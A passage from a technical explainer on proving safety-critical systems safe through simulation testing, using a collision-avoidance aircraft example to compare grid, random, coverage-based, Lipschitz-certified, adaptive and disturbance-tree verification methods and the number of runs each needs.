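Ullrich and Vybíral thought it reasonable to conjecture that the number of runs grows like (log *d*)/ε, though they weren't sure that this could hold for all sizes. Vybíral later helped to disprove it for large boxes. Trödler, Volec and Vybíral (2023), in *A tight lower bound on the minimal dispersion*, show that when ε lies between $1/(4\sqrt d)$ and 1/4, the number of runs must be at least of the order of

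$$\frac{\log d}{\varepsilon^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

In this range, halving the volume of the boxes nearly quadruples the number of tests needed. For boxes with volume below about $1/\sqrt d$, that number no longer grows logarithmically with *d*. Trödler and colleagues proved in 2025 that it then grows at least like $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$, and that the power of *d* in the lower bound rises toward 1 for still smaller boxes. Arman and Litvak's upper bound is of order $(d/\varepsilon)\ln\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so for small boxes the number of tests needed is probably close to linear in *d*.

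These lower bounds describe how fast the required number of runs grows, but they don't help in choosing how many to do. For 100 parameters and boxes of 5%, the constant proved in the 2025 paper gives a lower bound of less than one run.

These results are consistent with the exponential number of runs needed to find pockets that are narrow in every direction, because such pockets have tiny volumes. To catch cubes of width 0.1 in six dimensions, the tester would have to set ε to one millionth, and Rudolf's bound would then be 1.2 billion runs, over a thousand times as many as the grid. The theorems require few runs for boxes that severely restrict only a few parameters, but these pockets severely restrict all of them.

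The assumption may not hold when a large failure region lies diagonally. Suppose the aircraft fails when starting distance and speed match, so that the intruder arrives just as the aircraft crosses its path. Say this happens whenever the two values, as scaled in the cube, differ by less than 0.05. These scenarios form a diagonal strip that fills almost 10% of the space, but the largest box inside it fills only 0.25%. A fixed list of runs could hit every box that fills more than 1% of the space and still miss the strip. Random draws would hit it after about ten runs on average.

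### One run at the worst corner

The most powerful assumption in this section is *monotonicity*. Suppose each parameter has a harmful direction, in which moving it never raises the safety margin, and scale it so that 1 is the harmful end. Starting from any scenario *x*, the tester could change the parameters to 1 one at a time, and the margin would never go up. Hence

$$g(x) \ge g(1,1,\dots,1).$$

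If the aircraft passes in that one worst scenario, it passes in every scenario. The proof needs only one run, however many dimensions the scenario space has, and leaves no chance of a missed failure.

Even if the worst scenario fails, the assumption implies that there is only one failure region, because a path of failing scenarios connects every failure to the worst corner. The tester then only has to find the region's edge. Each passing run rules out failure in all scenarios that are no worse in any parameter. In six dimensions, a pass at 0.9 in every parameter rules out failure in 53% of the cube, while a pass at 0.5 does so for less than 2%.

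Few systems are monotone in every parameter. An intruder has no obvious worst bearing or relative height, for example. But the tester might accept that a longer sensor delay and a shorter starting distance never help. They can then fix both at their worst values and search the other four parameters, using ten values of each for a total of 10,000 runs. If all pass, no failure region spans a tenth of the range in each of bearing, height, speed and climb rate, however narrow it is in delay and distance. Without the assumption, the same number of runs could rule out only regions that span a quarter of the range in all six parameters.

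The fault at delays between 0.39 and 0.62 seconds, where readings arrive out of step with the software's update cycle, would make this claim false. The readings could be back in step at the longest delay, in which case all 10,000 runs would pass. Similarly, if the software has an emergency mode for close intruders, encounters that start nearest might be safer than those that start just outside the range at which that mode switches on.

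### Removing scenarios that can't happen

Many combinations of parameters are physically impossible or can't lead to a failure, and testing them wastes runs. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, base a coverage method on this fact. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants applicants to show that their tests cover the whole ODD, but hasn't settled how they should do this.

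Stefani and colleagues study VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system with five state variables: relative height, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory (the last instruction given to the pilot). Dividing these into bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. They reduce the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory to a single bin each, which leaves 192,000. They then remove encounters in which the aircraft could not close the height gap in time, even at its maximum rate of 3,200 feet per minute, and those in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416.

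The first reduction shrank the space by a factor of 288, far more than the second, which the abstract highlights as a cut of roughly 60%. Removing impossible scenarios typically saves a constant factor. A 60% cut is enough to offset adding one parameter with two values, but not one with three.

The time limit follows from physics if the intruder flies level, as it does in all the scenarios considered. If the intruder can also climb or descend, the limit has to allow for both aircraft's vertical rates, as the paper points out. The other removals are riskier. Two aircraft that are moving apart will keep doing so only if the software doesn't order a turnaround, and a tester would want to find a wrong "climb" advisory to an aircraft descending safely below the intruder. Collapsing the previous advisory into one bin could also hide a fault that appears only when the system reverses an earlier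 instruction. The reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations, as the paper claims, only if such faults don't exist.

### What a covered bin proves

Stefani and colleagues count a bin as covered if at least one data point from an executed scenario lies in it, and they require coverage of every bin that remains after the constraints are applied. Their existing data, 1.97 million rows, covered 2,001 of these 76,416 bins, or 2.6%. Before the constraints, the data covered 6,455 of 192,000 bins. If the rows had fallen at random, fewer than ten of those 192,000 would have stayed empty. The scenarios weren't designed for coverage. The method lists the missing bins for the tester to fill, and this list is probably its most useful output.

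A covered bin means only that someone ran a test there, not that the system behaved correctly at that point or throughout the bin. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Suppose all 76,416 bins were covered and every run passed. Each bin spans 30 feet of relative height, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second. Without a further assumption, the tests would be certain to hit a failure region only if it spanned at least two bins in each dimension (60 feet, 400 feet per minute and two seconds), and only for a level intruder. A smaller region could contain none of the test points.

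Coverage also depends on whether the simulator ran the scenario that the tester asked for. A world model is a neural network that generates the traffic and the camera images as the car drives, and it may respond to a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night with a daytime scene containing only vehicles. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage three times, for the conditions requested, for those that occurred, and for those supported by valid runs that aren't duplicates or simulator errors. It sorts runs into categories such as type of interaction, level of risk and failure mode, and its score combines the share of single categories reached with the share of selected pairs. The pairs resemble a covering array with *t* = 2, but only for some choices of two categories.

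Of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from one traffic simulator, 690 were errors of the simulation. A selection of 100 events made purely for coverage contained 58 invalid events and 17 real failures of the driving system. The paper's own method selected 99 real failures and no invalid events, at slightly lower coverage. The zero is less impressive because the method directly penalizes invalid events. In a check of 141 labels, exact agreement was only 41%, mostly because of disagreements over what counts as a duplicate.

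WM-Cov also includes a stopping rule. It ends a campaign when recent runs add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the estimated failure probability is precise enough. In one test it stopped after 66 runs. Even if 66 runs were independent and all passed, they would rule out only failing shares of about 4.4% or more. Cui and colleagues say that their evidence does not establish safety sufficiency.

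In a separate trial with a world model, only 304 of the 360 requested runs were complete. Losing that many runs would break the coverage guarantee of a tightly packed covering array. In the aircraft's 9,409-run design, every pair of slices occurs only once, so each lost run leaves 15 pairs untested.

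## Assuming a bound on how fast the safety margin changes

So far the tester has used little from each run except whether it passed. On a grid or in a covering array, a run with a margin of 3 counts the same as one with a margin of 0.01. The difference becomes useful if the tester assumes that the margin can't change too quickly between similar scenarios.

The *Lipschitz constant* L makes this assumption exact. For any two scenarios *x* and *y*,

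$$|g(x)-g(y)| \le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert_\infty,$$

where distance is again the largest difference in any one coordinate. With L = 10, changing each of the parameters by up to 1% of its range changes the margin by at most 0.1.

### What one passing run proves

Suppose the run at *x* passes with margin g(*x*). At a distance *r* from *x*, the margin is at least g(*x*) − L*r*, which isn't negative as long as *r* is at most g(*x*)/L. The run therefore rules out failure throughout the ball of that radius around *x*. Under this distance measure, the ball is a cube of side 2g(*x*)/L.

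*Synthesis of Controllers for Continuous Blackbox Systems* (Maderbacher, Windisch and colleagues, 2025) calls the region a Lipschitz ball, though it uses straight-line distance. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to check models against recorded data and calls the region an elimination neighborhood.

If the balls around the tests cover the scenario space, the system has no failures. This completeness claim leaves no probability of a missed failure, however small the failure region.

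Covering the space is also necessary. Suppose some scenario *y* lies outside every ball, and imagine a second system with the margin

$$\tilde g(y) = \max_i \left( g(x_i) - L\,\lVert y - x_i\rVert_\infty \right),$$

where the $x_i$ are the tests. This margin never changes faster than L allows, and it matches the log at every test, but it is negative at *y*. The tester can't tell which of the two systems produced the log. A single uncovered scenario is therefore enough to block the proof, unless the tester knows something more about the system.

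On a grid, the condition is easy to state. If the lowest margin in the log is *m* and the dispersion is *h*, the balls cover the space whenever

$$m \ge Lh.$$

With L = 10 and a lowest margin of 0.5, every ball has a radius of at least 0.05, so a centered grid with ten values of each parameter is enough to cover the space. That takes $10^d$ runs, the same number as for a minimum width of 0.1. If every margin is exactly 0.5, no design can cover the space with fewer runs, because each ball covers only $0.1^d$ of it.

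### How deep a failure has to be

A bound on the rate of change also limits how small a failure region can be. If the margin at some scenario is −ε, it is negative at every scenario less than ε/L away. These scenarios form a cube of side 2ε/L, unless a wall of the scenario space cuts it off. A tester who assumes that every failure region has a margin of −ε or lower somewhere is therefore also assuming that regions away from the walls are at least 2ε/L wide.

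The region needn't be any larger than that. A proof in *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (2026) places a cone of height ε and radius ε/L at a random point on an otherwise flat function. If the cone is inverted and the margin is zero everywhere around it, the cone is the smallest possible failure region of depth ε.

A failure surrounded by a higher margin sits inside a wider dip, because the margin can fall from *m* to −ε only over a distance of at least (*m* + ε)/L. With L = 10, a failure of depth 0.1 might be only 0.02 wide, but if the margin around it is 1, the dip is at least 0.22 wide. A tester who records margins can notice the dip without hitting the failure.

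This matters for the aircraft because their margin can't go below −1, the value for a collision. On the 4,096-run grid, where the dispersion is 0.125, a log of passes rules out failures deeper than L/8. If L = 4, it rules out encounters in which the aircraft come within 250 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically at the same moment. If L = 10, it rules out only failures deeper than 1.25, and no failure can be that deep. A tester who records only "pass" then learns nothing from the Lipschitz assumption, although one who records the margins may still be able to prove a great deal.

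### Failures of vanishing depth

For some systems, no finite number of runs can rule out arbitrarily shallow failures. Suppose the aircraft's lowest margin is exactly zero, in one encounter that the tester hasn't run. The aircraft never fails. But if its margin's true rate of change is below L, a second system could have the same margin in every test and a slightly negative margin in that encounter. More runs would only reduce how far below zero that margin could be.

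Maderbacher and colleagues handle this by choosing a threshold ε above zero. Their verification procedure ends with either a proof that the margin is never negative or a scenario whose margin is below ε, which may be a failure or only a close call. With ε = 0.1, the aircraft's tester would get either a proof or an encounter in which the aircraft come within 550 feet horizontally and 110 feet vertically. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that without the threshold, the procedure might never finish on a system whose margin approaches zero.

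An inexact simulator creates a similar problem. If its margins may be wrong by up to α, a run with a recorded margin of *m* proves safety only within a distance of (*m* − α)/L from the tested scenario. If the system's true margin is below α anywhere, the search can't prove the system safe, because the simulator's error could be hiding a failure there. *Certified Multi-Fidelity Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2023) proves the corresponding limit for optimization. Even if every reading is exact, an algorithm that can assume only that readings are accurate to within α can't guarantee its answer more tightly than α, up to a cap. Fast, crude simulators are therefore poorly suited to proving safety where the margin is small.

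### Regular grids and random samples

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to prove properties of a system from data instead of a model. One family of methods, the scenario approach, draws independent samples and allows a small share of the space to violate the property. When a tester is only checking a finished system, the approach's formula reduces to the one for a minimum volume, $(1-p)^N \le \delta$. Samari and colleagues object that a rare but critical violation can fall within the permitted share.

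A Lipschitz bound removes that share. The survey gives two versions of the result, which in terms of the margin are:

- With a grid, if the lowest margin is at least L times the dispersion, no scenario fails. The result is certain.
- With independent samples, if the lowest margin is at least L times a certain radius *r*, no scenario fails. The result has a stated confidence, because an unlucky sample can leave a large gap around the worst scenario.

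For uniform draws from the cube, *r* has a simple derivation. The worst scenario has a fixed position before the tester draws anything. A ball of radius *r* around it fills at least $r^d$ of the cube, even if it sits in a corner. The chance that all N draws miss this ball is at most

$$(1-r^d)^N.$$

Setting this probability to 5% with N = 10,000 and *d* = 6 gives *r* = 0.259. So with 95% confidence, at least one run was within 0.259 of the worst scenario, and its margin was at most 0.259 L above the worst scenario's.

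The table shows what this means for the aircraft.

| L | Lowest margin needed on the 4,096-run grid (certain) | Lowest margin needed in 10,000 random draws (95%) | Grid runs needed if the lowest margin is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 2.59 | 1 million |
| 20 | 2.5 | 5.17 | 64 million |

Unfortunately, the last row is probably the most realistic. Suppose relative height has a range of 2,000 feet. In encounters where neither aircraft maneuvers and vertical separation determines the margin, moving the intruder by a tenth of that range changes the separation by 200 feet and the margin by 2. L must then be at least 20, and possibly much more, because it must also allow for simultaneous changes in the other five parameters.

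With L = 20, the grid proves safety only if the aircraft stay at least 1,750 feet apart horizontally or 350 feet apart vertically at every moment of every run. Software that always kept them exactly 300 feet apart vertically when they were close would be safe, with a margin of 2, but the tester would need 15,625 runs to prove it.

Random draws are far less efficient than the grid here. Matching the grid's radius of 0.125 at 95% confidence takes about 785,000 draws, mostly because the worst scenario might sit in a corner. If the tester knew that the worst scenario was at least 0.125 from every wall, 12,300 draws would be enough. The tester can also check whether the balls around a random sample cover the cube. If they do, the proof is certain, however the tester chose the runs.

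The tester can check these conditions only after the runs, since they all depend on the margins. If a condition isn't met, the runs haven't settled whether the system fails somewhere. Samari and colleagues add that both kinds of sampling suit simulators better than physical experiments.

### Spending runs where the margin is low

A uniform grid wastes runs when the margin varies. A run with a margin of 2 covers a cube four times as wide as a run with a margin of 0.5 does, which in six dimensions means 4,096 times the volume. The tester should therefore place runs close together where the margin is low and far apart where it is high, but has to find those regions during the search.

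Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, analyze an algorithm that does this. It is a certified version of deterministic optimistic optimization (DOO), an older method that searches for the maximum of a black-box function *f*. The certified version also reports, after every run, a limit on how far the best value found so far can be from the true maximum. Bachoc and colleagues mention nuclear engineering, where a safety authority may want a guaranteed worst case, not just the worst case found.

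They don't discuss failure search, but their algorithm can search for failures if we set *f* = −g, because the highest value of −g is the lowest margin with its sign reversed. The steps below and the formula in the next part are derived from their results.

1. Run the scenario at the center of the cube. The whole cube is now the only active cell.
2. For each active cell of width *w* with center *c*, calculate the lowest margin that the cell could contain, which is g(*c*) − L*w*/2.
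3. Take the cell for which this number is lowest. Cut it in half along every parameter, which produces $2^d$ smaller cells, and run the center of each. The smaller cells replace the old one.
4. Stop if a run fails. Stop also if the number from step 2 is zero or more for every active cell, because the system then has no failures.

In step 2, the original algorithm subtracts L*w* because its proof allows the tested point to be anywhere in the cell. The version here subtracts half that, which is enough because it tests the center of each cell.

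The computing time apart from the simulations is small, of the order of *n* log *n* after *n* runs. The older Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm instead runs whichever scenario in the whole space currently has the lowest possible margin. Finding that scenario is a hard geometric problem, and Bachoc and colleagues report that the computing time is believed to grow like *n* to a power proportional to the dimension.

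For the aircraft, the tester can skip the first rounds and begin with the 4,096-run grid, whose cells are a quarter of the range wide. Any cell whose center has a margin of at least L/8 needs no further runs. Splitting a cell takes 64 runs, so the remaining 5,904 runs can split 92 cells, or 2.2% of the cube. For the new runs in those cells, a margin of L/16 is enough.

With L = 4, for example, 10,000 runs prove that the aircraft never fails, provided that at most 92 of the grid's cells have margins below 0.5 and every new run in those cells has a margin of at least 0.25. A uniform grid fine enough for margins of 0.25 to suffice everywhere would need 262,144 runs. Under the minimum-width assumption, the 5,904 new runs couldn't improve the guarantee. They can help here because runs need to be close together only where the margin is low.

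This is consistent with the earlier result that an adaptive search of *m* runs has at most an *m*ε chance of finding a randomly placed failing set of volume ε. That result applies when the system looks perfectly safe right up to the edge of the failing set. Under a Lipschitz bound, the safety margin must shrink as scenarios approach that edge.

### What the adaptive search costs

Bachoc and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed to find the maximum of *f* and certify it to within ε is roughly proportional to

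$$\int \frac{dx}{(\max f - f(x) + \varepsilon)^d},$$

where the integral runs over the whole space. Regions where *f* is far below its maximum contribute little. The result answered a question that Hansen, Jaumard and Lu had left open in 1991, when they proved the upper bound for one dimension and wrote that the extension to several "appears to be difficult".

To apply this to failure search, let *m* be the system's lowest margin and suppose that it's positive. With *f* = −g, the denominator becomes $(g(x) - m + \varepsilon)^d$. A tester who wants to show that the lowest margin isn't negative has to know it to within *m*, so ε = *m*, and the cost is roughly proportional to

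$$\int \frac{dx}{g(x)^d}.$$

The balls explain this formula. Near a scenario *x*, one run covers a cube of volume $(2g(x)/L)^d$, so the tester needs about $(L/2g(x))^d$ runs per unit of volume. Adding these up over the space gives

$$N \approx \left(\frac{L}{2}\right)^d \int \frac{dx}{g(x)^d}.$$

Consider a system with four parameters and L = 10. In 10% of the space its margin is 0.1, and in the rest it is 1. The integral is

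$$\frac{0.1}{0.1^4} + \frac{0.9}{1^4} = 1{,}000 + 0.9,$$

and multiplying by $5^4 = 625$ gives about 626,000 runs. A uniform grid has to be fine enough for the lowest margin everywhere, which means 50 values of each parameter, or 6.25 million runs. The adaptive search saves a factor of ten. It can't save more, because the low-margin tenth of the space accounts for 99.9% of the cost and needs the fine grid anyway.

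The example is slightly too simple, because a margin that obeys the Lipschitz bound can't jump from 0.1 to 1. With L = 10, it must rise over a distance of at least 0.09. If the low-margin region is a band covering the lowest tenth of one parameter, the rise adds about 33, or 3%, to the integral.

Halving the cells has a larger effect. At a margin of 0.1, a cell can be up to 0.02 wide, but repeated halving produces widths of 1/32, which is too wide, and then 1/64. Counting the algorithm's cells level by level for this band gives 1.72 million runs, which reduces the original 6.25 million by a factor of 3.6 rather than ten.

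The saving depends mostly on how much of the space has a low margin. If the margin were 0.1 only in a single cube filling 0.1% of the space, the formula would give about 8,000 runs, including those for the surrounding region where the margin rises. Halving would again multiply this by a small factor, but the uniform grid would still need 6.25 million runs. Adaptive certification therefore suits systems that are comfortably safe almost everywhere and marginal in a few small places, and helps much less with a system that is barely safe throughout.

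The counts above come from the geometry of the cells. The theorem can't give budgets like these because it holds only up to constant factors. In the proof, the example constants that relate the integral to the paper's own measure of the required budget differ by a factor of at least $128^d$, which is about 268 million in four dimensions. The theorem does show how the required budget changes with the shape of the margin.

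Every certifying algorithm also needs at least about as many runs as the integral gives, up to a logarithm and a factor that depends on the dimension. Bachoc and colleagues prove this with a more careful form of the two-systems argument. An algorithm that makes too few runs leaves at least two sizable balls unsampled in the region where *f* is near its maximum. The proof adds a small cone to *f* in one of these balls, or subtracts one. The algorithm gets the same values in every case and recommends the same point, and for at least one of the functions that point's error is larger than the certificate would allow.

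The cone has to fit under the Lipschitz bound, so its slope can be no more than L minus the steepest slope of *f*. If L is exactly right, there may be no room for a cone. In an example from Bachoc and colleagues, the function rises from the center of a ball at the full rate L in every direction, and the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, starting at the center, finds and certifies the maximum in two runs. In practice, the tester can hardly know the exact constant of an unknown system and has to use a larger one. Doubling L multiplies the adaptive estimate by $2^d$, or 64 for the aircraft.

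### Finding the worst case and proving it

An optimizer can find the lowest margin long before anyone can prove that it's the lowest. The clearest example in Bachoc and colleagues is a constant function, where the first point tried already gives the lowest value. But certifying that value to within ε takes on the order of $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ runs, because the algorithm has to check the whole space for a hidden dip.

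Suppose the aircraft had a margin of 0.5 in every encounter. With L = 10, the tester would observe its worst margin in one run but would need a million runs to prove even that no encounter has a negative margin. Being told the margin in every scenario in advance wouldn't reduce the number of runs needed, because the tester would still have to rule out every other system that fits the log. Bachoc and colleagues make the same point about algorithms that know *f* exactly.

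The two evaluation counts differ by a single term. To find a near-maximum, DOO has to explore the regions where *f* is clearly lower until it can dismiss them. To certify the result, it must also fill the near-maximal region with closely spaced points. A flatter function has a larger near-maximal region, which makes a good answer easier to find but harder to certify. On a completely flat function, DOO has no regions to dismiss but must fill the entire domain.

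When an optimizer has run for a long time and the lowest margin it has found has settled at 0.5, the tester knows that the search has stopped improving but can't yet claim completeness. The certified algorithm also reports the lowest margin that any scenario could still have, and the completeness claim depends on that number reaching zero.

Carpenter and colleagues found a similar gap experimentally. Their tool, ModelGuard, checks whether a neural-network model of a vehicle could have produced a recorded trace of the vehicle's behavior by trying random settings of the model's hidden parameters. One setting that reproduces the trace proves that the model could have produced it, just as one failing run proves that a system can fail. Showing that no setting works requires covering the whole parameter space with elimination neighborhoods.

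In three case studies with two to four parameters, the tool found matches with orders of magnitude fewer samples than it needed to cover most of the space. For a model race car with three parameters and L = 64, it could certify only about 60% of the space on average when there was no match, even though each sample took around ten microseconds. An aircraft simulation that takes one second per sample is a hundred thousand times slower.

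ModelGuard's percentage is a useful way to report an unfinished proof. The aircraft's tester could say that the runs have ruled out failure in 60% of the cube and list the remaining cells. However, 10,000 runs with margins of about 0.5 and L = 10 would rule out failure in at most 1% of the cube, because each ball fills a millionth of it. Calculating the exact share is also laborious when balls overlap, as it can require comparing every pair. Carpenter and colleagues instead use a statistical bound, with a stated risk that it's too high. The cells of the DOO algorithm don't overlap, so the tester can add their volumes.

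Proofs become practical when the set to be covered has few dimensions. Maderbacher and colleagues design controllers that read one input from the environment, such as temperature, and choose several settings in response. They need to prove a candidate controller safe only along the curve of settings it would use. Their procedure tests the point on the curve where safety is least certain and splits the curve there, repeating until Lipschitz balls cover the whole curve.

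For a simulated robot arm, design and proof together took a median of 310 runs. For a voltage-reference chip, the process succeeded in all 25 attempts. Evaluating the chip once on the circuit simulator took about ten minutes, so the team used a machine-learned stand-in that took about a second. The proofs apply to the stand-in. The method took the Lipschitz constant as an input, and Maderbacher and colleagues say that no guarantee of soundness is possible when the constant is unknown.

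### When the margin jumps

Software that switches between maneuvers can violate this assumption. If the collision-avoidance software commands a climb at one sensor delay and does nothing at a slightly longer one, the safety margin can jump, and no value of L is large enough. Maderbacher and colleagues note that if the jumps can be anywhere, no finite number of samples supports a conclusion.

The proof by covering balls still works with some jumps in the margin, because it needs the Lipschitz bound only between the worst scenario and each of the others. In other words, the margin must rise from its lowest point no faster than L. If the margin jumps from 3 to 5 when the software switches from climbing to descending, the proof still holds as long as this condition is met. It fails if the worst scenario is in a region where the margin drops abruptly and the margins just outside look safe.

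The fault at sensor delays between 0.39 and 0.62 seconds could be like that. On the 4,096-run grid, the nearest delays are about 0.38 and 0.63 seconds. Suppose the margin is 2 at both and the software fails everywhere in between. With an assumed L of 4, each run at those delays appears to rule out failure within half the range of every parameter, and the balls more than cover the faulty band. If the other margins on the grid are at least 0.5, the tester appears to have proved that the aircraft never fails, when it actually fails in 23% of the cube.

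The log contains no sign of this, because two runs can refute an assumed L only if their margins differ by more than L times the distance between them, and here the margins on either side of the fault are equal. A tester who trusted the proof would stop after 4,096 runs and miss a fault that a few random draws would have hit.

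## Disturbances that vary during a scenario

Each of the aircraft's six parameters keeps one value for the whole encounter. In a real encounter, gusts come and go, the intruder may keep maneuvering, and sensor noise changes from one reading to the next. To include such disturbances, the tester can divide the encounter into *K* time steps and let each of *m* disturbances take a new value at every step, which adds *mK* parameters. An intruder that picks a new turn rate and climb rate every second for 30 seconds adds 60 parameters to the original six.

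Trying every combination of two values for each of those 60 would take about 10¹⁸ runs. With 10,000 runs, the tester could do this for only 13 of them.

With random sampling, the minimum-volume formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Ten thousand clean runs still rule out a failing share of 0.03%, but this is now a share of all disturbance sequences. Suppose the software fails whenever the intruder keeps its climb rate in the upper half of its range for the first 20 seconds. Pilots often do this, but independent draws every second produce it only about once in a million runs, so 10,000 runs miss it 99% of the time. If the tester draws a new value every half second instead, it occurs about once in a trillion runs, although the intruder's behavior is the same. The tester could hold each random value for longer, but that assumes something about how intruders fly.

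### Searching a tree of disturbances

Different disturbance sequences can bring the aircraft to nearly the same situation. In 2006, Cheng and Kumar used this fact to verify systems under changing disturbances. They describe the system by its *state* *x*, which contains everything that affects how it will continue, and by an equation of motion d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*), where *u* is the disturbance. The search works as follows:

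1. Choose starting states so that every possible starting state is within a distance $\alpha_x$ of one of them. Choose disturbance values in the same way, with a largest gap of $\alpha_u$. These gaps are dispersions, as for a grid of scenarios.
2. From each starting state, simulate one time step under each chosen disturbance value.
3. Treat each resulting state as a new starting point and repeat, up to K steps.
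4. Stop if the margin of any trajectory falls below a threshold.

The number of branches multiplies at every step. To limit this growth, the tester can divide the state space into cells less than $\alpha_x$ wide and continue from only one state in each cell. This method, called *merging*, introduces a small jump whenever the search replaces a state with the one kept from the same cell.

The tree contains only some of the possible disturbance sequences, so a failing sequence could lie between them. Cheng and Kumar therefore relax the safety specification and search for any trajectory with a margin below ε instead of zero.

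Their proof depends on *resolution completeness*. A search is ε-resolution complete if it is guaranteed to find a trajectory with a margin below 0 in finite time whenever some trajectory has a margin below −ε. In the relaxed problem, the tester subtracts ε from every margin, so any trajectory that fails in the original system has a relaxed margin below −ε. The search must then find a trajectory with a relaxed margin below 0, or equivalently a real margin below ε. If the search finishes without finding one, no trajectory of the original system fails.

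If the search finds a trajectory with a margin between 0 and ε, it doesn't settle whether a failure exists. The tester can lower ε and search again with smaller gaps.

### How small the gaps have to be

Cheng and Kumar prove that the search is ε-resolution complete if

$$\lambda\,\alpha_x + \gamma\,\alpha_u < \frac{\varepsilon}{L_b}.$$

Here $L_b$ is the Lipschitz constant of the specification, which limits how much the margin can differ between two trajectories per unit of distance between them. The left side is an upper limit on the distance between any possible trajectory and the nearest one in the tree. With time steps of length δt, their two weights are equal to the sums

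$$\lambda = \sum_{i=0}^{K} e^{i L_x \delta t}, \qquad \gamma = L_u\,\delta t \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{i L_x \delta t},$$

where $L_x$ and $L_u$ limit how fast *f* changes with the state and with the disturbance.

The sum for λ has one term for the gap at the start and one for each of the K possible merges. A gap can grow by a factor of $e^{L_x\delta t}$ in every remaining step, so the earliest gaps matter most. The static Lipschitz proof had no growth factor because its constant already described the outcome of a whole run.

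Suppose a system has two state variables and one disturbance, each with a range of 1. All the Lipschitz constants are 1, the time step is 0.1 seconds, ε is 0.5, and each of the two terms gets half of the allowance.

| | 10 steps (1 second) | 50 steps (5 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on state gaps, λ | 19.06 | 1,550 |
| Weight on disturbance gaps, γ | 1.81 | 155 |
| Largest state gap | 0.013 | 0.00016 |
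| Largest disturbance gap | 0.14 | 0.0016 |
| One-step simulations with merging | 42,000 | 24 billion |
| One-step simulations without merging | 16 trillion | about 10¹⁵⁰ |

The last two rows use Cheng and Kumar's upper bounds, without their unspecified constant factors. For *n* state variables with range $D_x$ and *m* disturbances with range $D_u$, these are

$$\left(\frac{D_x}{\alpha_x}\right)^{n}\left(\frac{D_u}{\alpha_u}\right)^{m} \text{ with merging,} \qquad \left(\frac{D_x}{\alpha_x}\right)^{n}\left(\frac{D_u}{\alpha_u}\right)^{m(K+1)} \text{ without.}$$

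Merging removes the number of steps from the exponent, but a longer scenario still requires smaller gaps, so the required search still grows exponentially with the scenario's duration. Dividing the same second into 20 steps instead of ten has a much smaller effect. It raises λ to 36, because there are twice as many merges, and leaves γ almost unchanged.

Cheng and Kumar also suggest computing the smallest ε that a given simulation budget allows. With merging and 10,000 one-step simulations, the smallest ε is about 0.76 at ten steps and 63 at fifty. If the margin is the distance to an unsafe set inside this state space, it can't exceed 1. Every trajectory would then count as a near failure at fifty steps, and the search could prove nothing.

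### Whether merging is compatible with a black box

To merge states, the tester has to save the simulator's state, restore it later and measure how far apart two states are. The tester can do the first two without looking inside the system, by saving and reloading a snapshot. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) notes that a black-box model generally can't start from an arbitrary state, and that keeping suspended simulations is often impractical. The tester can instead replay the run from the beginning. If the restart times are spread evenly, a replay takes half as long as a full run on average.

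A search that compares states may merge two snapshots that agree on the positions and speeds of both aircraft but differ in a timer inside the avoidance software. It may then drop the one that leads to a failure. A sensor delay also adds to the state. With a delay of one second and steps of 0.1 seconds, the state includes ten readings that the software hasn't received yet.

A tester who can compare full states can see inside the system, so it is no longer a black box. The tester of the unmanned aircraft would also have to justify $L_x$ for the software's internal variables, and a mode switch could make that impossible.

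Access to the state wouldn't make the search feasible either. The relative position and velocity of the two aircraft alone make up six state variables. With the state gap from the 50-step example, each variable would need about 6,200 cells, and all six together would need about 6 × 10²².

Merging can also lose information when a failure depends on the order of events. Ernst and Fejlek describe this problem in a related method, which grows a random tree toward unexplored outputs. In their example, the output can change by at most one unit per second for 30 seconds, and a failure is a trajectory that goes both above 6 and below −6. Once the tree has filled the reachable area, it is very unlikely to find such a trajectory, because earlier branches already occupy the places the trajectory would have to cross. A tester who merges states can avoid this by adding flags that record whether the output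 has gone above 6 and whether it has gone below −6, and merging only states with the same flags.

### Cheng and Kumar's examples

Cheng and Kumar test their method on four small problems. In the first, a point mass moves past an unsafe square under a constant but unknown force between 5 and 15. With ε = 0.2, the tested force values can be 0.28 apart, so a few dozen runs are enough to verify that the mass misses the square.

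The second has an uncertain starting value and no disturbance. With ε = 0.5, the search returned a near failure, which was inconclusive. With ε = 0.05 and starting values about 0.00005 apart, it verified the system. λ depended heavily on the choice of units. It was about 10³² in the original units, but scaling one variable by a factor of 100 reduced it to 1,340.

In the third example, the disturbances change over time. A small unmanned aircraft flies for ten seconds at a speed of about 1 and must always end within 1 unit of its goal. Its speed can vary by 0.01 and its turn rate by 0.001. Both disturbances take new values every two seconds, so the five steps give ten parameters. After rescaling, λ was 105 and γ was 191. Cheng and Kumar used six speed disturbances and one turn-rate disturbance per step, and the search verified the aircraft.

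This case doesn't need merging. The aircraft starts from one known state, so only the disturbance gap matters, and four speed values per step satisfy the condition. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 complete runs, which a tester could carry out without saving or comparing states. The tester would still have to know the Lipschitz constants.

But the example is easy because the disturbances are small. Together they can move the aircraft only about 0.15 units in ten seconds. If both were ten times larger, the same approach would require more than 100 billion runs.

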